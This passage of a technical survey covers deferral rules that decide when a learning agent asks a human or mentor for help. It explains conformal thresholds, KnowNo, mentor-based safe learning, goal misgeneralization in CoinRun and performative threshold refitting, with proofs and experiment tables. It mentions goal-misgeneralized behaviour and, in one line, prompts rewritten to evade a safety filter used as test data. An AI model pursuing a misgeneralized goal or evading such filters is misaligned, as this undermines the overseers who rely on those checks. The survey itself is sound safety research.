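| Speed range in the test | Fast policy alone: average duration and speed | Switching rule: average duration and speed |
|---|---|---|
| 20–30 m/s | 33.6 s, 29.0 m/s | 38.7 s, 24.2 m/s |
| 20–40 m/s | 19.4 s, 35.1 m/s | 37.8 s, 23.9 m/s |
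| 20–50 m/s | 13.3 s, 36.0 m/s | 34.9 s, 25.3 m/s |

Cars using the switching rule drove more slowly to avoid collisions. But when the researchers varied the threshold to compare methods at equal safety, these cars drove faster than those using alternatives based on dropout or ensembles. The cars' actions determined what they met next, so the experiment tested the rule under policy-induced shift. The formal guarantee covers errors in the distance forecasts, not collisions, and some drives still ended early.

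Huang and colleagues also trained a single policy that received the margin as an extra input and could learn when to slow down. It lasted only 25.0 seconds in the 20–40 range. They suspect that it received only small margins during training and so never learned how to respond to large ones.

The switching rule slowed a real four-legged robot down when it predicted that position tracking would fail. The robot generally followed the planned path more accurately with the margin than without it, but took slightly longer. Each path was run only three times per condition.

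### When nobody checks the agent's own actions

All of these updates require observing how each step turned out. Huang and colleagues call this a tacit assumption and give cases where it is reasonable, such as a legged robot that learns about the terrain by walking over it. A failed grasp or a rejected form can likewise reveal an agent's error. *Efficient Online Conformal Selection with Limited Feedback* (2026) proves for several settings that an ACI update can still meet its success target on average when the agent gets feedback only on the options it selected.

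With deferral, feedback often comes only at steps where the agent did not act, because the helper's choice there shows whether the agent's proposal was right. If the agent acts and nothing visibly fails, it gets no feedback on whether the action was right. Treating such steps as successes would loosen the threshold just when the agent is making unnoticed mistakes.

Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2025), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, address this with *intermittent quantile tracking*. Their robot draws an interval around its planned action, and the aim is for the interval to contain the expert's action at a chosen rate. With qₜ for the interval's width, the update is

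qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + (γₜ/pₜ)(errₜ − α) × obsₜ.

Here obsₜ is 1 if the expert gives a label and 0 otherwise, and pₜ is the probability of getting one. The width changes only when there is a label, and dividing by pₜ makes up for the missing labels. For example, if labels arrive at a fifth of steps, each one counts five times, so the average change is the same as with a label at every step.

With errors of at most 1, a constant step size of 0.05 and labels at 20% of steps, the bound has a margin of 25/T, or 25 percentage points over a 100-step task. The proof averages over which labels arrive, so the bound is best read as a limit on the expected miss rate. An individual run can do worse, since there is about a 1% chance that 20 steps pass without a label. The method also needs the correct value of pₜ, which is hard to know if people intervene because they expect a mistake.

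*ConformalDAgger* uses this interval to decide when to ask for help. Past a threshold width, the simulated robot becomes more likely to ask as the interval widens, while the real robot always asks. Zhao and colleagues tuned this threshold by hand so that the robot asked few questions at first. The guarantee therefore covers how often the interval contains the expert's action, not how often the robot errs when it acts alone.

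In the main simulation, a robot arm carried a cup to a goal over 15 rounds, with retraining after each round. The expert intervened at random at 20% of steps and switched to a different goal in round 5:

| | ConformalDAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Steps with expert help before the switch | about 20% | close to 30% or below |
| Steps with expert help in round 5 | about 60% | about 30% |
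| Highest miss rate | 40% | 100% |
| Miss rate at the end | 20% | 40% |

ConformalDAgger's robot also learned the new goal faster. SafeDAgger requested less help after the switch, while LazyDAgger requested more. Comparing miss rates somewhat favors ConformalDAgger because EnsembleDAgger wasn't designed to produce intervals. The researchers built intervals for it using three times the spread of its networks' actions.

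A real robot arm had to wipe a line off a whiteboard with a sponge. The expert gave 50 demonstrations with a straight stroke and later changed to a zigzag. Over 25 runs, ConformalDAgger's requests for help rose to about 35 time steps after the change, while EnsembleDAgger's and SafeDAgger's rose only slightly. LazyDAgger's requests followed a similar pattern to ConformalDAgger's but did not occur in every run. After retraining, the robot made a clearer zigzag with ConformalDAgger than with EnsembleDAgger or SafeDAgger.

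The main shift in these experiments was thus a change in the expert, which makes a different action correct in the same state, rather than a policy-induced shift. Zhao and colleagues came closer to a policy-induced shift when they moved the robot's starting position. ConformalDAgger performed about as well as the earlier methods in that test, and also when neither the expert nor the environment changed.

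### Random checks and their price

Dividing by the probability of a label also works for the conformal controller. Suppose a reviewer checks a random 5% of accepted actions. Each error found counts as 20, which is all that a 2% target allows in 1,000 steps. With η = 0.05, one such error lowers the threshold by almost its full range, and the threshold takes about 1,000 steps to recover. Reducing η to 0.0025 restores the smaller drops of about 0.05 but raises the limit on expected accepted errors after 10,000 steps from 2.2% to 6.2%.

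Talli, Popovski and Simeone (2026), in *Risk-Aware Online Conformal State Probing*, have the agent request random checks itself. Their agent controls a remote device whose state it can only estimate, unless it pays to ask for the true state. It asks whenever the estimated chance of a bad action is at least μ, and otherwise with a small probability ρ. If the agent asks and its planned action turns out to be bad, the threshold changes in one of two ways:

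- if only the random check caught the action, μ falls by η(1 − ρ − α)/ρ;
- if the score had already flagged it, μ rises by ηα.

α is the tolerated share of bad actions that go ahead without a request, which equals one minus the sensitivity Luijkx and colleagues target. With α = 30% and ρ = 10%, one bad action the score missed cancels 20 it flagged.

The guarantee holds however the agent's actions affect later states, but it tightens slowly. With η = 0.05 and 95% confidence, the margin above α is 32 percentage points after 1,000 bad planned actions and 9 after 10,000. If one planned action in 20 is bad, reaching 10,000 takes 200,000 steps.

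Talli and colleagues tested the method in a simulated environment with 30 states, where each action influenced the next state. Over 100,000 steps, the missed share met its 30% target whether the agent's estimates were accurate, overconfident or underconfident. A policy trained to ask at about the same rate missed as many as 40%. This is direct evidence that a threshold can adapt to states the agent causes, though the environment was very small and asking always revealed the best action. Limiting the missed share also does not limit the accepted-error rate, for the reason given earlier for ASkDAgger.

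Not every online guarantee extends to such feedback. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (Skalse, Pona and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that must either output a prediction set or ask for the correct answer, and cannot do both. A deferral rule faces the same choice when nobody checks the actions the agent takes unaided. The learner asks at random and uses each answer to work out how every candidate threshold would have performed. With 32 candidates and 10,000 cases, it asks about 4.6% of the time, and its expected coverage is at most 22 percentage points below the chosen level. With a million cases, the shortfall is under 5 points.

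Skalse and colleagues assume that the whole stream of cases is fixed in advance. Their proof compares the learner with the best single threshold on that stream. If a different threshold would have led the agent to different cases, the two cannot be compared on the same stream. Their tests on image data and on prompts rewritten to evade a safety filter satisfy the assumption, because the learner's choices had no effect on later inputs.

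### Correcting for outcomes that only some actions reveal

Even with feedback on every action the agent takes, the outcomes can be a biased sample. If the agent defers in most off-track states, the outcomes of its own actions will come mainly from routine ones. A threshold that fits those outcomes may be far too loose for off-track states.

Qiao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Online Conformal Prediction Under Adaptive Logging*, analyze this problem for a system that chooses among several actions, where only the chosen action's outcome is observed. They aim for *counterfactual coverage*, which means that each action's prediction sets cover its outcomes across all cases, including those where the system chose another action. ACI controls average coverage only over the observed outcomes. In one of their examples, sets with a nominal coverage of 90% contained only about 42% of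 the outcomes that a rarely chosen action would have produced.

Their method keeps a separate αₜ(a) for each action a and replaces the error in the ACI update with a weighted one:

Zₜ(a) = errₜ(a) / πₜ(a) if the system chose a, and 0 otherwise,

αₜ₊₁(a) = αₜ(a) + γ(α − Zₜ(a)).

Here πₜ(a) is the probability that the system chose action a in that situation. When the system chooses an action that had a 5% chance of selection, the error counts 20 times as much. On average, Zₜ(a) therefore equals the miss rate the action would have had if the system had always chosen it.

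The guarantee requires that the system record the correct probabilities for its actions, that no hidden factor affect both choice and outcome, and that every action have a probability of at least π_min in every situation. Under these conditions, with high probability, the largest gap between actual and target coverage shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√(T × π_min), where T is the number of rounds. With a minimum probability of 1%, 10,000 rounds give about the same precision as 100 observations.

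A second version adds a model that predicts each action's chance of a miss and uses the weighted outcomes only to correct the model's mistakes. It stays accurate if either the model or the probabilities are right. The table gives the largest coverage gap for any action, in percentage points:

| | ACI | Weighted | Weighted, with model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 actions | 25.2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
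| Simulation, 20 actions | 41.8 | 7.4 | 6.5 |
| Simulation, wrong probabilities | 25.2 | 25.2 | 3.0 |
| Fashion recommendations, women | 2.3 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| Fashion recommendations, men | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| Stock portfolio | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.9 |

The large improvements all come from simulations that Qiao and colleagues designed to have strong selection bias. On the recommendation and stock data, ACI's gap was already small and weighting made little difference.

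An ordinary deferral threshold violates the minimum-probability condition because the agent always acts on one side of the threshold and never on the other. To meet the condition, designers would have to let the agent occasionally act when the rule says to defer, which may be unacceptable where mistakes are serious. Randomly asking the helper when the rule says to act is safer, but it shows only how the helper judges the proposed action, not what happens when the agent carries it out.

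The correction also covers only one step at a time. Qiao and colleagues consider what a different action would have produced at a point the system reached, but not the states that a different sequence of actions would have led to. Their weights can show that an agent's unaided actions are unreliable in the off-track states it has visited, but not how often it would reach those states under a looser threshold.

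## Guarantees that rely on a dependable helper (2023 to 2025)

The rules in the previous section tighten a threshold after errors have occurred. If a dependable helper is available at every step, designers can instead try to keep the agent out of states for which they have no evidence. One way is to calibrate the threshold on complete tasks in which every action was correct. Another is to have the agent ask for help whenever its situation is too far from those in which the helper has already shown it what to do.

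### Calibrating on whole tasks

Ren and colleagues call their robot planner KnowNo. The steps of a longer task are not independent draws from one distribution, but separate tasks can be. KnowNo therefore treats a whole task as one calibration case:

1. Draw N tasks at random. In each, take the correct action at every step and record the situations that follow.
2. At every recorded step, note the model's confidence in the correct option.
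3. Score the task by the lowest of these confidences.
4. Choose a cut-off c that about a share ε of the tasks fall below, using the same small correction as in ordinary split conformal prediction.
5. In a new task, collect at each step all options with a confidence of at least c. If there is exactly one, carry it out; otherwise ask.

If the model's confidence in the correct option is 0.9, 0.35 and 0.8 at the three steps of a task, the task's score is the lowest value, 0.35. With 99 calibration tasks and ε = 10%, c is the tenth-lowest score. The same c applies at every step.

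Dividing a 10% tolerance among 50 steps instead would leave only 0.2% for each. Ren and colleagues consider such methods too conservative. Scoring whole tasks avoids the problem because several difficult steps in one task count as a single failure.

A calibration set can also be unrepresentative by chance. The researchers therefore calibrated to a stricter level, so that the guaranteed success rate would hold with 99% confidence for the particular set they drew. With 400 tasks, guaranteeing 75% success means calibrating for about 80%. Labeling 400 multi-step examples took about four hours.

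### Why the guarantee holds

The proof compares the robot's run with a *reference run*, an imagined run of the same task in which every action is correct.

1. The reference run comes about in the same way as the N calibration runs, so all N + 1 are exchangeable. With probability at least 1 − ε, its lowest confidence is therefore at least c.
2. The lowest confidence is at least c exactly when all of them are. In these tasks, the prediction set contains the correct option at every step of the reference run.
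3. The robot starts in the same situation as the reference run, so its first set contains the correct option. If the set contains nothing else, the robot carries that option out. If it contains other options too, the robot asks, and the helper picks the correct one.
4. Either way the robot takes the correct action and stays on the reference run, so step 3 applies again at the next step, and so on to the end.

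The robot therefore succeeds on at least a fraction 1 − ε of tasks. Step 3 of the proof requires the helper to answer every question correctly. If the right option is "none of these", the helper must also name the missing action.

This is a version of the first-error argument from imitation learning, applied to the share of runs that contain an error instead of to T separate error rates. Nobody has to estimate the policy-induced shift, because it begins only in tasks that already count as failures. However, the threshold must be much stricter, because a single accepted error makes the whole task count as a failure.

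### Tests with real robots

In the multi-step experiment, a robot arm sorted three toy food items according to a person's preferences. The instructions revealed only some of the preferences, which made many decisions ambiguous. Ren and colleagues set a target of 75% and ran 50 trials. They compared KnowNo with a simpler rule that adds options in order of confidence until their combined confidence reaches a set level. They had tuned that level in simulation to match KnowNo's success rate.

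| | KnowNo | Simpler rule | No help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct plans | 76% | 76% | 41% |
| Completed tasks | 74% | 72% | 38% |
| Steps with help | 58% | 72% | 0% |
| Tasks with help | 92% | 100% | 0% |

The result is close to the target, but with 50 trials the true rate of correct plans could plausibly be anywhere from 63% to 86%. The researchers simulated a person who always answered faithfully, so they did not test the assumption about the helper. The robot also finished only 4 of the 50 tasks without asking for help.

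KnowNo makes up for a weak model by asking for help more often. In a kitchen task with a single decision, the researchers replaced their main language model, PaLM-2L, with GPT-3.5, which was strongly biased toward options D and E. The share of correct plans stayed at 87%, but the share of tasks that involved help rose from 67% to 86%. *CoFineLLM* (2025) tries to reduce help requests by fine-tuning the language model to produce smaller prediction sets.

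In the kitchen test with PaLM-2L, the robot planned correctly in 87% of tasks, above the target of 85%, but completed only 76%. The guarantee does not extend to task completion, because the proof assumes that the text given to the model describes all relevant objects and that the robot can carry out the actions it chooses.

### When the helper makes mistakes

After a wrong answer, the robot is in a situation that does not occur in any calibration run, so nothing is known about whether its later prediction sets contain the right option. Suppose the helper answers wrongly with probability h. Counting every wrong answer as a failed task gives

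failure rate ≤ ε + h × (average number of questions per task).

In a 50-step task where the agent asks questions at a fifth of the steps, a helper who answers 5% of questions wrongly can add as much as 50 percentage points to the failure rate. To limit the increase to 5 points, the helper must answer no more than 0.5% of questions wrongly. Some wrong answers will do no lasting harm, so the actual failure rate may be much lower, but there is no way to tell from the calibration data.

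*Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions* (2026) criticizes KnowNo for assuming correct answers and ignoring how easy its questions are to answer. The paper proposes a way to generate questions that people can answer easily when a robot is looking for an object.

### When several actions are correct

If someone asks for a soda, the robot can bring the Coke or the Sprite, and each choice leads to a different next situation, but a calibration run can follow only one. At each step, Ren and colleagues choose the acceptable option with the highest model confidence, so that each task again has a single reference run.

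To keep the robot on the reference run, the helper must pick the highest-ranked acceptable option from the robot's list, which is ordered by confidence. If a Coke and a Sprite are both acceptable and the model ranks the Coke higher, a helper who picks the Sprite has made no mistake, but the robot leaves the reference run and the proof no longer applies.

*Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (Wang, He and Kantaros, 2024) extends the method to teams of up to 15 robots that move household objects in a simulator. The robots choose their actions in turn, and each robot's language model receives all earlier decisions as input, so one robot's choice changes the next robot's input even within the same time step. The method treats all the decisions in a mission as one sequence, for example 60 decisions for 15 robots over four time steps, and scores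 the sequence by its least confident decision. Most of these missions have many correct plans. As in KnowNo, the calibration runs follow the correct action that the model scores highest, and the person must choose that action too.

The researchers tested 110 missions, each with 30 calibration sequences, and repeated the experiment 50 times:

| Target | Correct plans, GPT-3.5 | Decisions with help, GPT-3.5 | Decisions with help, Llama 3-8B | Decisions with help, Llama 2-7B |
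|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 94.6% | 4.4% | 8.9% | 25% |
| 95% | 96.6% | 8.1% | 15.6% | 40% |

Both targets held, but this test was easier than the food-sorting task. GPT-3.5 produced correct plans in about 88% of the same missions without help, just by taking the option with the highest confidence. The team also finished its plan before any robot moved, so no model had to respond to an unexpected physical result. An early mistake could still mislead later decisions through the text the models read.

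### When the tasks change

The survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out that KnowNo's guarantee still assumes calibration tasks and new tasks are exchangeable. If a tenth of new tasks are of a kind absent from calibration, and the robot fails all of them, a 90% guarantee falls to 81%.

Wang and colleagues suggest a robust form of conformal prediction that keeps its coverage for every distribution within a chosen distance of the calibration distribution. Designers would have to decide in advance how large a change to allow for.

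### Learning from a mentor when mistakes are irreparable

KnowNo needs a few hundred correctly performed tasks before it starts. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that starts with no data and may meet almost any sequence of inputs. Some mistakes cannot be repaired, so the agent cannot learn by trial and error. It learns only by asking a helper, called a *mentor*, who shows what they would do in the current situation.

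At step t, the agent sees an input xₜ and either asks or takes an action yₜ. Let μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) be the probability that this action avoids a catastrophe at step t, given that none has happened so far. The probability of getting through the whole run is the product

μ₁(x₁, y₁) × μ₂(x₂, y₂) × … × μ_T(x_T, y_T).

The agent never observes these probabilities. Its *regret* is the mentor's product on the same inputs minus its own.

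The chance of getting through every step is a product, so a few risky steps can make it very small while barely changing long-run averages like those in the previous section. Suppose 100 of 10,000 steps carry a 5% risk each and the rest carry none. The average risk is only 0.05% per step, but the chance of getting through all of them is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the total regret over a run to approach zero as T grows. They also want the share of steps at which the agent asks for help to approach zero, so that it becomes self-sufficient.

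The agent cannot test actions for itself, so it relies on an assumption called *local generalization* to apply the mentor's answers to new inputs. Under this assumption, if the mentor chose an action for an input x′, taking that action for another input x is at most L × (distance between x and x′) riskier than taking the mentor's action for x. The constant L limits how quickly old advice becomes unreliable as inputs grow less similar.

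### Why occasional questions can be too few

Local generalization alone is not enough to avoid catastrophe. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help approaches zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1. This means that in some environments the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe and the agent is almost certain to cause one. The only general way to prevent this is to keep the share of steps with questions from approaching zero.

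The proof constructs such an environment by dividing the interval from 0 to 1 into many equal sections and tossing a coin for each to decide which of two actions is right. The right action carries no risk. The risk of the wrong action is zero at the edges of the section and rises toward the middle as steeply as L allows. Because both actions are safe at the edges, the right action can switch from one section to the next without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore provides no information about any other.

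Suppose L = 1 and the agent may ask 1,000 questions in a million steps, with inputs spread evenly over 25,000 sections:

- At most 4% of the sections ever contain a question. In the others the agent has to guess, and about half of its guesses are wrong, which makes at least 480,000 wrong actions.
- A wrong action carries a risk of at most 0.002%, and 0.001% on average.
- The risks add up to 4.8, so the chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−4.8), or 0.8%.

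The number of sections must be far larger than the number of questions, or the agent could learn the right action in most sections. It must also be far smaller than the number of steps, because the risk in each section shrinks as the sections get narrower.

### Asking when far from earlier questions

The negative theorem depends on a mentor whose policy can be arbitrarily complicated. The positive theorem assumes that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class and that one of two further conditions holds:

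- The class has a finite *VC dimension*, which is the largest number of inputs to which its policies can assign two actions in every possible combination. In addition, the inputs must not be too concentrated in any small region.
- The class has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure of complexity. In this case an adversary may choose the inputs one by one.

The second condition rules out even some very simple classes. Policies that choose one action above a cut-off and another below it have a VC dimension of 1 but an infinite Littlestone dimension.

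The algorithm gives a weight to each policy in a finite approximation of the class. At every step it does roughly the following:

1. With a small probability, ask the mentor and lower the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise, draw a policy at random according to the weights and look up the action it proposes.
3. Among the stored questions that the mentor answered with this same action, find the one closest to the current input.
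4. If it is farther away than a distance r, ask the mentor, follow the answer and store the case. If it is closer, carry out the proposed action.

Step 4 is a deferral rule with distance as its score and r as its threshold. The agent's designers compute r from the planned number of steps T and the number of input features n, without logged data, so a change in the state distribution cannot invalidate r the way it invalidates a fitted threshold. The rule relies on assumptions about distance instead of assumptions about how often each kind of state occurs.

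The proof limits both the number of wrong actions and the harm each can do. Learning from the random questions keeps the number low. The distance rule keeps the harm low, because the agent takes an action only if the mentor chose it for an input within distance r, and local generalization then limits the extra risk to L × r. The regret is therefore at most

(number of wrong actions) × L × r.

With one feature, L = 1 and a million steps, r is 0.0001 and the number of wrong actions is on the order of 100, so the regret is on the order of 1%. The agent asks at about 10% of steps. These figures leave out constant and logarithmic factors, which may be large. Longer runs have more wrong actions, but r shrinks faster than their number grows, so the regret falls in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)), again ignoring logarithmic factors.

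### When actions determine later states

The 2024 model lets the agent's actions affect later inputs, but it compares the agent and the mentor on the inputs the agent encountered. If the goal is to earn reward, this comparison can miss most of the lost reward. Suppose one action leads to a high reward at every later step, the other leads to a low one, and the choice can't be reversed. After the wrong choice, the mentor could do no better than the agent from the same state, so the agent appears to perform perfectly from then on.

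Plaut and colleagues left this problem open in 2024. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) solves it under similar assumptions. The next state now depends on the current state and action, and the mentor performs a separate run from the same starting point. Regret is the mentor's expected total reward on the mentor's states minus the agent's expected total reward on the agent's states, with rewards between 0 and 1. In the example above, an agent that makes the wrong choice at the first step has a regret of T − 1, the maximum after a shared first step.

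The algorithm follows the same plan, with slightly different settings. To analyze it, the researchers ask what the mentor would earn in the states the agent visits, which splits the regret into two parts:

- *State-based regret* is the mentor's reward on the mentor's states minus what the mentor would earn in the agent's states.
- *Action-based regret* is what the mentor would earn in the agent's states minus what the agent earns there.

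State-based regret measures the cost of the policy-induced shift. To limit it, the sequel assumes local generalization for the environment's responses as well. Copying the mentor's action from a state within distance r changes the probability of any event at the next step by at most L × r. If the agent takes M wrong actions, the two state distributions can differ by at most about M × L × r, and this difference can cost that much reward at each of the T steps:

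state-based regret ≤ about T × M × L × r.

Without the last two factors, this would be the quadratic bound from imitation learning, where M = Tε and a single error could lead to completely different states. Here, each wrong action resembles something the mentor did nearby, so it shifts the state distribution only slightly. Because M × L × r approaches zero as T grows, the regret per step does too.

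This kind of resemblance may be hard to find in practice. Changing one digit of an account number barely changes the text of a form but sends the payment to a different person. Plaut and colleagues reply that a good description of the situation would place such cases far apart. The agent needs accurate distances based on that description, though not the description itself.

### What vanishing regret promises in a finite run

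In the sequel, the regret per step and the share of steps with questions both shrink in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table gives this factor, leaving out constants and logarithms:

| Steps in the run | 1 feature | 2 features | 10 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 38% | 52% | 84% |
| 1,000 | 18% | 32% | 73% |
| 1 million | 3.2% | 10% | 53% |
| 1 billion | 0.6% | 3.2% | 39% |

With ten features, halving the factor takes about four million times as many steps, because the mentor's answers have to cover the whole space of situations and the number needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the regret and the number of questions grow almost as fast as T when n is large, and that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They suggest that starting with a set of recorded demonstrations could greatly improve the bounds.

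The guarantee applies to longer planned runs, not to later steps in the same run. Measured against a mentor who makes no mistakes, the total regret in avoiding catastrophe cannot fall as a run goes on. It is smaller for a run planned to be longer because the designers choose a smaller r, which makes the agent require closer precedents from the start. With one feature, r is about 0.03 for 1,000 steps and 0.001 for a million. An agent set up for 1,000 steps that keeps running for a million still uses the looser threshold, so the bound for the longer run does not apply to it.

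Low regret also means only that the agent does nearly as well as the mentor. If the mentor has a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each step, both the mentor and an agent with zero regret have a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues write that where no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

The sequel also assumes that the agent sees the complete state and that nothing earlier affects what happens next. Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, drop both assumptions. Their agent considers huge losses possible, although the real environment never produces them. After a long period of good rewards, anything unprecedented therefore seems very risky to the agent, and it yields to a mentor whenever the value it predicts falls below a fixed threshold. They prove that the agent eventually performs about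 as well as its best mentor at almost all steps, and that no new kind of event with a short enough description occurs under the agent's control before it has occurred under a mentor's. However, no computer can run this idealized agent exactly, and the performance guarantee again compares it with mentors who start from the agent's own history.

### Recognizing an unfamiliar situation

Both papers by Plaut and co-authors rely on an agent that can tell when a situation is unfamiliar. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tests how well a trained agent does this in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere in the test. The agent had learned to run to the right and often jumped over the coin on the way. A second agent, trained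 on the test levels, served as the helper.

The researchers took their thresholds from the first agent's training runs. For example, the agent might ask for help whenever its confidence was lower than in 80% of the recorded steps. On 1,000 test levels, the share of steps with requests was very close to the planned percentage. But with scores based on the agent's action probabilities, most requests came too late, at the right-hand wall, after the agent had already passed the coin.

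Asking for help at random, at the same rate, worked better than using any of these five scores and about as well as an anomaly detector applied to the screen or to the agent's internal representation of it. Random requests probably helped because some came early in the level, when the helper could still lead the agent to the coin.

The screen contained enough information for a good rule. When the researchers used the test levels themselves to train a rule for asking, it asked at 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent, and it performed far better than the others. But the first agent's internal representation seemed not to include the coin, since running to the right had always been enough in training. A level with a misplaced coin would therefore look familiar under a distance computed from that representation.

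## Refitting a threshold on data that the threshold itself changes (2020 to 2026)

Once an agent is running, its designers can collect new data instead of relying on old logs. They record what happens under the current threshold, fit a new one to those records, deploy it and repeat. Each refit uses states that the agent reached with its deferral rule active. But the new threshold again changes which states the agent reaches, so the records are out of date as soon as it goes live.

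### A refit that undoes itself

The two-state example compared a loose rule, which accepts 98% of off-track actions, with a tight rule, which accepts 50%. The table shows how each rule's apparent accepted-error rate depends on which rule was running when the designers collected the data.

| | Data from the loose rule | Data from the tight rule |
|---|---|---|
| Off-track steps | 28.6% | 1.6% |
| Accepted-error rate computed for the loose rule | 10.5% | 1.6% |
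| Accepted-error rate computed for the tight rule | 6.8% | 1.3% |

On data from the loose rule, both rules miss the 2% target, so the designers switch to the tight one, which comes closer. Its error rate in use is only 1.3%. But off-track states are now rare in the data, so the loose rule appears to have an error rate of 1.6%. A refit that picks the loosest acceptable rule therefore restores the loose rule, the error rate returns to 10.5%, and the cycle repeats. The 6.8% and 1.6% estimates never match the error rate in use, because each applies one rule to the states that the other produced.

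A finer choice of rules does not break the cycle. Let b be the share of off-track actions that the current rule accepts. For every routine step there are 0.008/(1 − b) off-track steps, and the 2% target leaves room for 0.0286 accepted off-track actions per routine step. Dividing the second number by the first gives the share that the refitted rule accepts:

new b = 3.57 × (1 − b), up to the maximum of 98%.

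Refitting leaves a rule that accepts 78% of off-track actions unchanged, and that rule has an error rate of exactly 2%. If the rule starts at 77%, however, repeated refitting moves the share it accepts to 82%, then 64%, and then back and forth between 98% and 7%. Each refit overshoots by a factor of 3.57, even with unlimited data. Moving only a fifth of the way to the refitted value each time works much better. Starting from 98%, the share then goes to 80%, 78.3% and 78.1%.

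### Stable rules and optimal rules

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, introduced a general framework for this problem. A prediction is *performative* if it influences what it predicts. For example, a forecast of an epidemic can lead to measures that slow the epidemic down. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying the model or threshold θ, and let ℓ(z; θ) be its loss on a case z. Then θ is *performatively stable* if no alternative θ′ does better on the data that θ produces:

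average of ℓ(z; θ) over D(θ) ≤ average of ℓ(z; θ′) over D(θ), for every θ′.

A rule is *performatively optimal* if no other rule has a lower loss when each is measured on the data that results from using it. For a threshold with an error target, "best" means the loosest threshold that meets the target. By that standard, the 78% rule is stable and neither of the original two rules is.

*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) repeats an example with no stable point from the 2020 paper. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1. The outcome is 0 if the prediction is above one half and 1 otherwise, so retraining on the latest data makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever.

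Retraining does converge to a single stable model if

ρ = εβ/γ < 1.

ε limits how much the data change when the model changes. The ratio β/γ describes the curvature of the loss and limits how much the best model changes when the data change. The condition also requires the data to change smoothly with the model. Decisions based on a cut-off often violate this requirement. Farina and Perdomo illustrate this with public schools in Wisconsin, which offer extra help to students whose predicted probability of graduating is below a cut-off, so a student's chance of graduating jumps at that point.

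A stable solution is not necessarily a good one. Farina and Perdomo cite constructed cases in which the stable solution has the highest loss of all.

Much of the later work concerns how to reach a stable point. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) points out that a learner must redeploy to reach one, but that redeploying too eagerly can shift the data enough to prevent convergence. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) proves that retraining on data from earlier rounds as well as the latest one converges for a broader class of problems.

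### Loosening a threshold in guarded rounds

A stable threshold is little comfort if the agent makes many mistakes on the way to it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*, instead keep the average loss below a limit α in every round. Like conformal policy control, their method starts from the safe end. In their notation, a higher threshold λ is more cautious:

1. Deploy a threshold that is certain to be safe, such as one that defers everything.
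2. Collect n cases under the current threshold λ.
3. For each looser threshold λ′, compute its average loss on these cases and add two margins, c + τ(λ − λ′).
4. Deploy the loosest λ′ whose total is at most α.
5. Repeat until the threshold moves by less than a set minimum.

The margin c covers sampling error. The other margin, which Li and colleagues call the *performativity guard*, covers the shift that the new threshold will cause, and it grows with the size of the step.

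The main assumption is that moving the threshold by some amount changes the distribution of losses by at most γ times that amount. The average loss of any fixed threshold then also changes by at most that much. If τ is at least γ, the proof for one round is short:

loss of λ′ on its own data ≤ loss of λ′ on the old data + γ(λ − λ′) ≤ measured loss + c + τ(λ − λ′) ≤ α.

The method divides the tolerated chance of failure, δ, among all the rounds, so every deployed threshold meets the limit α with probability at least 1 − δ. If the threshold has moved from its starting value, the final loss is also within a chosen distance of α, so the result is not needlessly cautious. The proof also requires the loss to fall continuously as the threshold tightens.

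In the experiment, a simulated lender used a deferral rule that automatically approved applications with a low enough predicted risk of default and sent the rest to a human reviewer. Applicants could lower their predicted risk by up to 0.3, and did so whenever that would get them approved automatically. The loss was the share of all applications that the lender approved automatically and that ended in default, and its limit was 30%. Each round used 2,000 cases.

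The method stayed within its limit for every τ above the measured sensitivity, which was at most 1.38, and for some values below it. Larger values of τ led to smaller steps and more rounds. The limit was lenient because the researchers had balanced the data so that half of the applicants defaulted, which meant that approving everyone would have produced a loss of 50%. The researchers could check γ because they had programmed the applicants' response, whereas a real lender would have to guess it.

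A poor guess can greatly increase the number of rounds needed. In the two-state example, suppose the loss is accepted errors as a share of all steps, and the threshold is the share of off-track actions the rule accepts. The sensitivity γ is about 2.9 if the 98% rule is among the options, because the off-track share climbs steeply near that end. If the designers started with a rule that defers every off-track step, the first round could raise acceptance by only 0.4 percentage points. Reaching 80% would take about 260 rounds, even with unlimited data in each. If they excluded every rule above 80% in advance, γ would be 0.04 and four rounds would be enough. But to choose that limit, they would need to know how the agent behaves under rules they have not tried.

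### Recalibrating among agents that react

In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny and Dixit use rounds without a guard. Their problem is a vehicle that must cross the paths of other vehicles, which change course in response to it. The vehicle forecasts where the others will be and keeps a safety margin q around each forecast. Wider margins make it drive differently, the others react, and the forecast errors change. The method works as follows:

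1. Run the planner with the current margins and record 250 encounters.
2. Use ordinary conformal prediction on the largest forecast errors in these encounters to compute new margins q̂.
3. Change each margin to (1 − γ)q + γq̂, where γ is now a smoothing weight.
4. Repeat until the margins barely change.

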